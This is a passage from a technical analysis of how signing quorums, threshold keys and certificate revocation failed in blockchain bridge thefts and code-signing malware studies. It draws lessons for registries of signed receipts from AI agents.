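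IoTeX, another blockchain project, lost about $4.4 million from its bridge on 21 February. IoTeX's *Security Incident Update* traces the loss to a single owner account that could replace the program that checked validators' signatures. The thief installed a version that skipped the checks. Adding more validators would not have helped, because the owner account could be used to bypass their signatures. IoTeX reported detecting the theft "within hours", but Rekt's *IoTeX* (2026), published on a website for anonymous authors, credits an outside investigator with the first warning. IoTeX has promised multi-signature control and a 24-hour delay.

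Accountability schemes for agents also have owner accounts like this, such as the one that controls Sello's registry. Whoever maintains the accountant's checking software has similar power, because they could make it accept anything. These accounts need at least as much protection as the signing keys.

### Several keys lost through one weakness

Ronin, a bridge for players of the video game Axie Infinity, required signatures from five of nine validators. In March 2022, thieves gained control of five and took about $624 million. The game's developer ran four of them. The fifth belonged to an organisation that had once allowed the developer to sign on its behalf, and nobody had withdrawn that access, so an intruder in the developer's systems could reach a quorum. Ronin's operators noticed the theft only six days later, when a customer could not withdraw money. That June, the Harmony bridge,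 which required two of five keys, lost about $100 million after thieves obtained two.

Humanity Protocol, a blockchain identity project, lost an estimated $36 million in June 2026. The Defiant's *Humanity Protocol Traces $36M Hack to Single Malware-Infected Machine* summarises the project's own report. Any three of six owners' keys could control the project's bridge on Ethereum, and three other keys controlled its token on a second blockchain. One developer's computer held backups of both sets of three, plus the key to an administrative wallet. Someone had put them there by mistake around June 2025, and an intruder obtained all seven keys through malware on the computer.

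Investigators did not know when the intruder first got into the computer or obtained the keys. If the keys had been used to sign receipts, a cautious auditor would have had to backdate the revocation to the time of the backup, putting about a year of records in doubt.

The thief also used the stolen keys to take ownership of the token's controls on the second blockchain, and still owned them when the project published its report. Replacing the original keys could not undo the transfer. Key rotation could create the same problem for agents. If a registry lets anyone who holds an operator's current key choose the next one, a thief can register their own key and lock the operator out. The registry should therefore require some other proof of identity before changing the key, or at least a delay during which the operator can object.

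AFX Trade, a cryptocurrency exchange, divided 10,000 voting units among seven validators, and its bridge needed 6,667 of them to approve a withdrawal. On 22 July 2026 an attacker submitted signatures from five validators, which together held 7,142 units, and took about $24.15 million. The *Newsletter* (2026) of BlockSec, a blockchain security firm, summarises AFX's explanation. On 9 July someone on Telegram had tricked a developer into downloading a project that contained malicious code. From the developer's systems, the attacker reached AFX's internal systems and then the validators' signing authority. If five organisations had run those validators on unconnected systems, the attacker would probably have needed five break-ins.

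AFX's bridge also had a delay, but a delay protects an operator only if somebody is watching and can react in time. The bridge held each withdrawal for 200 seconds so that someone could dispute it, according to the security firm Halborn, and the attacker's withdrawal still went through. Rekt's *AFX Trade* reports that an outside firm, Blockaid, raised the alarm and that AFX first responded in public three hours later.

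The same validators had been in place since the bridge opened in May. Rotating their keys would probably not have protected AFX while the attacker still had access to its systems.

### Threshold signing in real use

The quorums at Ronin, Humanity and AFX used separate keys. Two other thefts in 2026 tested threshold signing, with shares of a single key.

Chainflip, a service for swapping assets between blockchains, had 150 validators, and each signature required 100 of them. It changed the key every three days, as White notes in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) describes a review of Chainflip's version of FROST, the threshold scheme explained earlier. If each key share had an independent 5% chance of theft, a thief's chance of getting 100 of the 150 would be about 1 in 10⁹¹.

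On 21 November 2026 an attacker took about $12.6 million from Chainflip's Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults. According to Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026), the attacker used stolen key shares to make valid signatures that "the Chainflip protocol never requested". Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* relays the company's account of how the shares were stolen. The attacker registered as a validator the day before, paying the minimum deposit, and never joined the group entitled to sign. But registration allowed the attacker to connect to the other validators, and a flaw in a networking library let the attacker run code on their machines and extract their shares.

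The shares were on different machines, but the same networking software exposed them. Chainflip's account doesn't point to a weakness in FROST, which protects a key only until an attacker has enough shares. Rotation did not help because the attacker needed only about a day. Chainflip has so far published only the first part of its report, so details may change.

The signing process itself failed in the theft from THORChain, another service for swapping assets. THORChain lost about $10 million in May 2026 to an attack that combined three minor flaws in its software for GG20, an older threshold scheme. Peterson (2026) puts the loss at $10.7 million and reports that a single validator, out of more than 100, was able to take the money. THORChain halted signing within eight minutes. The attack affected only one vault, and blockchains for which THORChain used a different signature scheme were not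 exposed.

THORChain had already planned to replace GG20, but it kept using this weaker scheme partly because it wanted to hold its own signers accountable. According to THORChain, the standard versions of the replacement it preferred lacked "identifiable aborts", the ability to tell which participant has disrupted a signature. In November 2025 it hired a company to add that feature, but the theft happened before the new scheme was in use.

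Trail of Bits found a different kind of flaw while reviewing Chainflip's software, and later in several other threshold systems. When the participants created a key together, one of them could secretly raise the number of shares needed to use it. Signatures made with the expected number of shares could then have been invalid, though the flaw would not have let anyone steal the key. An operator could guard against it by making a test signature with the minimum number of holders before registering a new key.

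### Genuine signers who approved the wrong thing

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit without stealing its signers' keys. The signers held separate keys, but they all reviewed transfers on the same web page, which the thieves had altered. Each signer saw what looked like a routine transfer and used a genuine key to approve a different one.

Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, gave administrative control to a five-member Security Council, any two of whom could act for it. According to BlockSec, an attacker used phishing or misleading requests to get two members to sign harmful instructions in advance. On 1 April 2026 the attacker used those signatures to take control, and about $285 million left Drift in twelve minutes. Drift's *Recovery plan for affected users* later put the loss at $295 million and, citing the forensic firm Mandiant, attributed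 the attack to a group affiliated with North Korea.

The attackers had prepared for months. They posed as a trading firm, met Drift contributors at conferences in several countries, and deposited more than $1 million of their own money to build trust, according to Travers Smith. CoinGape's *Drift Hack Update* reports a later statement from Drift that malware had also exposed contributors' devices. BlockSec wrote its analysis before Drift had published a full post-mortem, so it is still uncertain how much the attack relied on deceiving the two signers and how much on malware on their devices.

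Drift's signers could not have seen any harm when they signed, because their signatures had no immediate effect. Solana's durable nonce feature keeps a signed instruction valid until someone submits it, which let the attacker wait for a convenient moment. Nelson's delegation receipts limit this risk for agents by having a start and end time, provided that the period is short. A waiting period would also have helped, but the decisions of Drift's council took effect immediately. Four Pillars' *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* attributes the exploit to the low threshold and the lack of other safeguards, and contrasts Drift with Resolv, a project that had failed ten days earlier with no multi-signature.

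Kelp DAO's bridge relied on a single verifier, a computer system run by LayerZero Labs, to confirm that customers had sent tokens from another blockchain. On 18 April 2026 attackers fed the verifier false data, and it signed a confirmation of a transfer that had never taken place. The bridge then released tokens worth about $292 million. The attackers did not need to steal the verifier's key. LayerZero's own monitoring showed nothing unusual because only the verifier received the false data.

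BlockSec's *Weekly Web3 Security Incident Roundup* (2026) concludes that a second verifier with its own data sources would have rejected the false message. A second verifier that consulted the same servers would presumably have signed it too. Kelp noticed the problem in time to block another attempt, worth about $95 million. LayerZero then announced that its verifier would stop signing for applications that used it as their only verifier. Auditors of agents could likewise refuse to be an operator's only auditor.

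Auditors who certify facts about the outside world face a similar risk. The exchange Ostium relied on signed reports of market prices. In July 2026, according to BlockSec, an attacker gained the authority to sign those reports, submitted false prices and took about $23.75 million. Ostium's program confirmed who had signed the prices but could not check whether they were true. An accountant who receives a signed statement of an agent's bank balance or test results has the same problem unless a second source confirms the statement.

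### Mistaking deception for key theft

Gravity Bridge, which connects Ethereum to the Cosmos group of blockchains, lost $5.4 million at the end of May 2026. Early reports, such as one by the news site Parameter, named a stolen validator key as the likely cause. A few days later, *Gravity Bridge $5.4M Denom Mapping Exploit (Explained)* (Anmol, 2026) found "no key compromise". The attacker had corrupted the bridge's register of tokens, and genuine validators then signed withdrawals that looked valid according to that register. Anmol could not fully determine how the false entries got in, and Rekt's *Gravity Bridge* notes that the project's team had published no post-mortem. The cause is unconfirmed, though key theft now looks unlikely.

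Investigators made the same mistake about Alephium, another blockchain project with a bridge. Blockaid, the firm that discovered the theft, and others first blamed stolen keys, but MEXC reports that Blockaid and Alephium later withdrew that explanation. According to Alephium, attackers had tricked the bridge's legitimate signers into signing "cryptographically valid but unauthorized messages".

In both cases, specialists with access to a public ledger saw valid signatures on improper withdrawals and assumed that someone had stolen the keys. An accountant with one disputed receipt and no public ledger would have even less evidence for telling key theft from careless signing. The difference matters to the accountant because key theft may excuse an operator, whereas carelessness in what it signs may not.

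Honest keyholders can also come under suspicion. After the Humanity theft, the well-known investigator ZachXBT suggested that the project might have staged it, and dropped the idea only after tracing the stolen funds. In the AFX case, a website for viewing blockchain records gave the five validators' addresses the same label as the thief's wallets, "AFX Trade Exploiter". BlockSec points out that blockchain records alone cannot show whether someone stole AFX's validator keys or misused them in some other way.

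About $71 million of the proceeds of the Kelp theft reached a blockchain called Arbitrum, where a council of twelve keyholders can make changes if nine of them agree. The council briefly altered the system to move the money out of the thief's address without the thief's key. It acted openly and with advice from law enforcement, and the victims may get their money back. But the transaction looked as if it came from the thief's address, which shows that an entry under someone's address does not always prove that the person's key signed it. If the administrators of an agents' log or registry have similar powers, they should disclose them in advance and record each use.

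### Counting holders instead of keys

The table lists the main cases by how the quorum failed. Losses are approximate.

| Case | Needed to approve | What the attacker obtained | Loss | Time to detection | Best source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk, 2026 | One wallet | Access to that wallet | 10.9 million Dusk tokens | Shut down after 1 hour 43 minutes | Project's post-mortem |
| IoTeX, 2026 | One owner account | That account | $4.4 million | Within hours | Project's early report |
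| Ronin, 2022 | 5 of 9 validators | 5 validators | $624 million | 6 days | Secondary accounts |
| Harmony, 2022 | 2 of 5 keys | 2 keys | $100 million | Same day | Secondary accounts |
| Humanity, 2026 | 3 of 6 keys on Ethereum | 7 keys from one computer | $36 million | Not stated | News summary of project's report |
| AFX, 2026 | 6,667 of 10,000 voting units | 5 of 7 validators | $24.15 million | Same day, by an outside firm | Security firms' analyses |
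| Chainflip, 2026 | 100 of 150 shares | Enough shares to sign | $12.6 million | Not stated | Project's preliminary report |
| THORChain, 2026 | A threshold of validators | Control through flaws in the signing software | $10 million | Halted within 8 minutes | Project's report |
| Bybit, 2025 | Several signers | Genuine signatures | $1.5 billion | Same day | Secondary accounts |
| Drift, 2026 | 2 of 5 signers | Genuine signatures | $285–295 million | Same day | Project's statements and outside analyses |
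| Kelp, 2026 | One verifier | A genuine signature | $292 million | Same day | Security firm's analysis |
| Gravity, 2026 | A quorum of validators | Genuine signatures, probably | $5.4 million | Team replied 7 hours after the first alert | Outside analyses, no post-mortem |

The number of keys explains little about these losses. Humanity's rule required three signatures, AFX's in practice required five and Chainflip's required 100, yet one infected computer, one tricked developer or one faulty library was enough to defeat each of them. A more useful measure is the smallest number of unrelated failures that would let someone forge a signature, and by that measure all three quorums were hardly stronger than a single key.

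Different cases call for different kinds of separation. Keeping the keys in different organisations, on unconnected systems, would probably have stopped the thefts at Ronin, Humanity and AFX. Chainflip's validators already ran on separate machines but needed different networking software. At Bybit, Drift and Kelp, the thieves did not need the keys, so only a separate check of what was being signed could have helped.

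If any two of the furniture maker, its bank and its auditor can sign a receipt, they should also find out who maintains each other's computers. If the furniture maker and the auditor use the same IT contractor, an intruder could go through that contractor to get both of their keys, which are enough to sign a receipt.

Quorums can still make theft harder, despite these failures. The thieves at Dusk and IoTeX needed control of just one wallet or account, whereas Drift's attackers spent months and more than $1 million on their attack. Separate keys also help investigators see which signers' keys were used. AFX could immediately identify the five validators' keys that had signed, but Chainflip could not get this information from its threshold signatures.

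### Quorums that held leave no report

The table contains only failures. If a thief had stolen only two of AFX's seven keys, no money would have moved, and AFX might never have noticed the theft or had a reason to announce it. Case reports therefore cannot show how often quorums fail, or even whether they fail less often than single keys.

Suppose 100 bridges rely on a single key and 400 rely on a quorum, and five of each kind fail in a year. A list of the failures would be evenly split, even though the single-key bridges failed at four times the rate (5% versus 1.25%). Calculating real failure rates requires a count of all bridges of each kind, including those that nobody attacked.

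Totals of money lost are also misleading because they include thefts in which no keys were stolen. Rekt cites a count by the security firm PeckShield of eight major bridge thefts in 2026 by mid-May, worth $328.6 million together. Kelp accounts for almost nine-tenths of that sum, and the attackers there stole no keys. The total is therefore poor evidence for better key storage, which made no difference in the Kelp case.

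The people who write these reports have an interest in how the thefts are explained. A project that has lost its customers' money would rather blame a skilled attacker than its own carelessness. IoTeX called its theft "a sophisticated, professional operation", although the attacker needed only one account. Halborn ends its analysis of AFX by advertising its own key management reviews. These interests are a reason to give more weight to details that outsiders can check on a blockchain, such as amounts and times, than to explanations of how the attacker got in.

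Several security firms monitor public ledgers, and in most of these cases someone noticed the theft within hours. But they noticed only once the money was missing, which can be long after the break-in. AFX's attacker first got in 13 days before the theft, and Humanity's keys had been on the infected computer for about a year.

If AFX's attacker had used the validators' keys to sign a false statement about a past event, as someone forging agent receipts would, no balance would have changed and Blockaid would have had nothing to detect.

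An operator can look for forgeries without waiting for a dispute. Chainflip could tell the attacker's signatures from its own because it knew which signatures its network had requested. The furniture maker could similarly list every receipt its system asked to have signed, and compare the list each day with the receipts under its name in the public log. A receipt that appeared only in the log would suggest a stolen key. The list would have to be stored where a thief with access to the signing system could not change it, and the comparison would miss any forgery the thief kept out of the log.

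## Measurements of revocation and rotation in practice

Researchers can use signed Windows malware to measure how often certifiers revoke the certificates they should, because it provides a large set of signatures that nobody should trust any more. Case reports cannot show this rate. In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, presented in February 2026, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues examined 3,216,113 signed Windows files that at least three antivirus programs had flagged as malicious. About 1.3 million were malware, such as ransomware, and the rest were unwanted programs, such as adware.

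They sorted the files by how the attacker had obtained the signature:

1. If the signature did not match the file, or Windows could not read it, they called it invalid. Attackers often copy such signatures from other programs. This group has 1,287,115 files.
2. If the certificate came from an authority that Windows does not trust, they called it untrusted. This group has 15,035 files.
3. The other 1.9 million files had signatures under 23,252 certificates from recognised CAs. If the CA had revoked the certificate and given "key compromise" as the reason, they counted the key as stolen.
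4. If the CA had given "privilege withdrawn" as the reason, they concluded that the attacker had got the certificate under a false identity. They searched a database of registered companies to see whether the attacker had impersonated a real company or invented one.
5. They gave the same label to other certificates with the same public key or nearly the same name.

Of the 11,797 malware-signing certificates from recognised CAs, 238 were classed as stolen and 298 as obtained under false identities. The other 11,261 (95%) got no label, usually because the CA had not revoked the certificate or had given no useful reason for revoking it. An unnoticed theft was unlikely to be classed as stolen, so the figures for stolen keys mostly describe detected thefts.

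### Fewer than one in five revoked

CAs had revoked 2,072 of the 11,797 certificates, or 17.56%. The danger is smaller than that figure suggests. Of the 228,206 malware files signed with these certificates, 178,376 had an unrevoked certificate, but only 91,346 still passed Microsoft's checking tool. Many of the others probably failed because the certificate had expired and the file had no timestamp. Expiry would not stop forged receipts in a scheme like Sello, where every receipt has a log time.

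*Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitraş, 2017) found that CAs had revoked 27 of 111 abused certificates (24.32%), a higher rate than Zhao and colleagues later found. This is weak evidence of a decline, because the sample is small (the 95% confidence interval is about 17% to 33%) and the two teams collected their certificates differently. CAs may even have improved, since most of the revocations that Zhao and colleagues found were of certificates issued in recent years, especially after 2019.

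### Effective dates that came too late

If a CA sets the effective revocation date too late, malicious files signed before that date stay valid. Zhao and colleagues checked 1,354 revoked certificates that had signed timestamped malicious files. In 322 cases (23.78%), the CA had chosen a date after the first known abuse, which left 2,792 malicious files valid. In the 2017 study, CAs made the same mistake with 7 of the 27 revoked certificates.

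CAs did much worse when they had to estimate when the abuse began. In 941 of the 1,354 cases they used a hard revocation, which cancels every signature and so cannot miss any malware. All 322 errors must therefore be among the other 413 certificates:

322 / (1,354 − 941) = 322 / 413 ≈ 78%.

The researchers had hindsight and may have known of malware that the CA had never seen. But an agent registry would face the same difficulty, and it could not fall back on hard revocation as easily, because old receipts cannot be replaced. A registry should therefore be able to move an effective date back when new evidence appears, and an accountant should look up the date again before relying on an old check.

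*The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) found wrong dates for 45 of 891 soft revocations, though a summary table in the same paper gives 62. This error rate is much lower than the one above, but the two aren't comparable because the 891 certificates included many with no known malware, for which no date could count as wrong. The largest error was 1,019 days.

### An operator that does not know

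VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus programs, first detected malware signed with stolen keys an average of 66 days after it was signed. For malware signed with certificates obtained by impersonating a real company, the average was 25 days. The 66 days exclude the time from detection to revocation and any time between the theft of the key and its first use.

Zhao and colleagues found that owners kept signing genuine software with 77.78% of the stolen certificates after the theft, but the paper does not report how many certificates that percentage is based on. The researchers infer that these owners had not noticed the theft. Some may have known and kept signing until they had a replacement, but that is unlikely to explain so high a share.

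Each day between the theft of an operator's key and its revocation adds honest receipts that the revocation will put in doubt. At 1,000 receipts a day, 66 days add 66,000, as in the earlier example of a theft on day 10. No security companies hunt for forged receipts, so one could easily go unnoticed for longer than 66 days.

Revocation then takes further time. In 2017, Kim and colleagues checked CAs' revocation lists daily for about five months and compared them with the dates when malware was first discovered. For 254 certificates, the median delay was 38 days, but a few cases that took years raised the mean to 171.4 days. These figures exclude certificates that CAs never revoked.

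The two means add up to about 237 days from the first forgery to the revocation, or 237,000 honest receipts. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different years and different sets of certificates, but it suggests that an operator should plan for a doubtful period lasting months.

### Certificates that nobody can revoke

CAs had not revoked 9,725 of the certificates that signed malware. For 3,789 of these (38.96%), it may now be too late. A CA normally issues customers' certificates under an intermediate certificate, which has its own key and its own expiry date, and the trouble starts when the intermediate certificate expires:

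1. To check a program, Windows looks for revocation notices at an address given in the publisher's certificate.
2. The CA has to sign those notices. The general standards do not strictly require it to use the intermediate certificate's key, but Windows by default expects that key.
3. Once the intermediate certificate has expired, the CA may have to destroy its key. A European standard that some CAs follow requires this.
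4. The CA can then no longer sign a new notice that Windows will accept.
5. The malware still passes, because its timestamp shows that the attacker signed it while the certificates were valid.

Zhao and colleagues call these "ghost certificates". They identified them from data about the revocation lists, without asking a CA to try revoking each one, but a major CA confirmed that it could not revoke one they reported because an intermediate certificate had expired. Another certificate, from 2016, had signed more than 60 harmless files before it signed malware, including a sample linked to the hacking group APT27. Its CA confirmed that it could not revoke the certificate. Windows now blocks that sample, but other malware signed with the same certificate still passes.

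The number will grow, since every intermediate certificate eventually expires. Zhao and colleagues recommend that Windows accept revocation notices signed with a separate key, which the CA could replace when necessary.

Agent registries could easily run into the same problem, even if they don't copy the Windows design. A dispute over a receipt may begin years after the certifier's key has expired. The certifier may also have gone out of business, as happened with the CAs behind 411 of the ghost certificates. Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026), a CA that wants to stop supporting validation early must give software makers 90 days' notice, but notice does not keep a revocation service running. A certifier of agents could name a successor in advance with the power to revoke its certificates. The successor's key would also need protection, because a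 thief could use it to revoke genuine certificates.

### Revocations that never arrive

Publishing a revocation does not guarantee that anyone will see it. Kim and colleagues found 13 revocation lists that were never available during their study and 788 certificates that gave no address for checking revocation. Another 278 certificates appeared on revocation lists and later disappeared from them. One CA said a flaw in its system had been removing certificates from the lists once they expired, and it fixed the flaw after hearing from the researchers.

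When Windows gets no answer to a revocation check, it generally continues anyway, because the user may be offline. Nelson's protocol for agents similarly lets an offline verifier skip the check. That may be reasonable when an agent has to act immediately, but an accountant examining a receipt months later can wait for an answer, and should treat the receipt as unverified until one arrives.

CAs also revoke certificates one at a time, but an impostor may hold several. Sectigo revoked one attacker's two earliest certificates, effective from the day of issue, but the attacker then obtained 16 more from it under false identities. Zhao and colleagues found 315 groups of related certificates in which CAs had revoked some and left others active. The names in a group often differed only in punctuation, capital letters or an invisible character. Three CAs revoked certificates after the researchers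 reported them. A registry of agents could prevent some of this by restricting the characters in operators' names.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

All these studies depend on malware that somebody detected. To estimate how much they were missing, Kim and colleagues borrowed a method that biologists use to count wild animals. They compared two collections of abused certificates, one from the security company Symantec and one from VirusTotal. If the collections contain n₁ and n₂ certificates, and p appear in both, the estimated total is

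N = n₁ × n₂ / p.

Suppose one collection has 200 certificates, the other has 150, and 50 appear in both. The second collection then contains a quarter of the first. If it also contains a quarter of all abused certificates, the total is 200 × 150 / 50 = 600, although the two collections together contain only 300.

With the real data, the estimate was 2.74 times the number that Symantec and VirusTotal had seen between them, so the two had found about 36.5% of the estimated total. At least 1,004 to 1,786 unrevoked certificates were signing malware at any one time. The true number is probably higher, because security companies share samples, which makes the overlap larger than chance would produce and lowers the estimate.

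The method could work for agents too. If an operator and its bank each searched independently for forged receipts, the overlap between their findings would indicate how many both had missed.

### What owners do when they know

The Windows figures mix owners who never learned of a theft with owners who were slow to act. The response to Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, separates the two. The flaw let outsiders read parts of a web server's memory, possibly including its private key, without leaving a trace. Once it became public in April 2014, every affected site had reason to replace its key and revoke the old certificate.

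Most owners of websites vulnerable to Heartbleed were slow to replace and revoke their certificates. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (Liang Zhang and colleagues, 2014) tracked the certificates of the million most popular websites. Three weeks after the bug was announced, more than 73% of the vulnerable certificates had not been replaced and more than 87% had not been revoked. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric and colleagues, 2014), which identified vulnerable sites by a different method, found that only 10% had replaced their certificates. Of those, 14% had kept the same private key, so anyone who had stolen the key could still have used it.

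An operator that replaces a stolen key without revoking it may feel that it has dealt with the problem, although the thief's copy still works. A registry could address this by asking, whenever an operator registers a new key, whether the old one might have leaked.

A certificate can be renewed without rotating its key. Zhao and colleagues found 226 public keys that appeared in more than one abused certificate, 56 of them because a renewal kept the old key. Agent certifiers that want regular key rotation should refuse to certify the same key twice.

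### New rules on storage and lifetimes

Since 2022, the CA/Browser Forum has tightened several rules for publicly trusted certificates.

| Rule | Before | After | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage of publishers' signing keys | Software protection or a TPM allowed for ordinary certificates | Certified hardware for all | 1 June 2023 |
| Revocation after evidence of key theft or signed malware | Within seven days, as of 2018 | Within 24 hours | 15 April 2024 |
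| Maximum life of a code-signing certificate | 39 months | 460 days | 1 March 2026 |
| Maximum life of a website certificate | 398 days | 47 days, in stages | March 2026 onward |

The CA/Browser Forum voted three times on the key storage rule. *Ballot CSC-6* (2022) failed in March 2022. A month later, *Ballot CSC-13* (2022) passed, requiring hardware certified to at least FIPS 140-2 Level 2 or Common Criteria EAL 4+, including hardware that a cloud provider runs. *Ballot CSC-17* (2022) then postponed the start to give everyone about a year to prepare.

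The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-18* (2023) introduced the stricter revocation rules. The 24-hour deadline for revocation starts when the CA obtains evidence, so it does not shorten the time that a theft goes unnoticed. The current requirements also call for CAs to backdate a revocation where appropriate. A CA may not issue a new certificate to a publisher that it knows has lost control of its keys in two attacks, unless the software maker allows it. This should encourage publishers to guard their keys, but it also gives them a reason not to report a second theft. A registry of agents that copied the rule would give operators the same reason.

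There is little evidence yet of what the storage rule has achieved. Zhao and colleagues describe it as a notable improvement but did not measure its effect. The latest timestamp in the malware they studied dates from April 2024, less than a year after the rule took effect. A certificate issued under the old rule on 31 May 2023 could last until the end of August 2026, so some publishers may have kept keys outside certified hardware until then.

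The CA/Browser Forum's *2025-10-17 Minutes of the Code Signing Certificate Working Group* (2025) record the opinion that theft is relatively rare and that hardware tokens significantly hinder it, although well-funded gangs can get round the tokens. Zhao and colleagues' labels suggest that theft is more common, since 238 of the 536 labelled malware certificates (44%) are attributed to stolen keys. Neither source is conclusive, because the minutes give unnamed participants' views and the labels rely on CAs' stated reasons, which may be wrong if an impostor reports a theft that never happened.

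The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025), which passed with no votes against, shortened the maximum lifetime of code-signing certificates. The change will probably do little to stop impostors, who abused even Microsoft's 72-hour certificates. According to the minutes, about 95% of abused certificates already lasted only one year. Zhao and colleagues found one-year lifetimes for 84.22% of certificates obtained under false identities and 29.25% of those on genuine software. One view in the minutes was that the new limit removes a useful warning sign, because honest publishers used to choose longer certificates more often than impostors did.

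The 460-day limit could do more against key theft, by stopping a thief from using an old key for years. But the malware is detected after 66 days on average, about a seventh of that limit, so most stolen keys will still be valid when the theft is discovered. An operator that wants rotation to reduce the damage needs to change its keys at least every month or two.

The CA/Browser Forum has a stricter rule for timestamping authorities, whose role resembles that of an agent log keeper. These authorities may use a private key for at most 15 months, even though its certificate can last more than 11 years. If the certificate lasts longer than 15 months, the authority must also remove the key from its hardware module within 18 months of issue. At least two trusted staff members must witness and sign off on the deletion. This provides partial proof of destruction, which forward-secure keys lack,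 but the witnesses work for the authority, and it may keep existing backups that contain the key. An agent log keeper could adopt the rule with an outside witness and no backups.

### Measuring agent receipts

Nobody seems to have published comparable measurements for agent receipts, because the designs are so new that there is little to measure yet. Registries could make later studies much easier by recording, for each revoked key, when the operator noticed the problem, when the operator reported it, the effective revocation date and the reason. Researchers studying Windows had to reconstruct most of this information from antivirus data.

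A public log would also let anyone count the receipts signed with a revoked key. Nobody can do the same for software, because no complete record of signed programs exists. Readers of the log could not tell which receipts were forged, especially if the contents are encrypted, as in Sello. Operators would have to publish the number of forged receipts themselves, and an operator that wanted to disown its own payments could exaggerate it.
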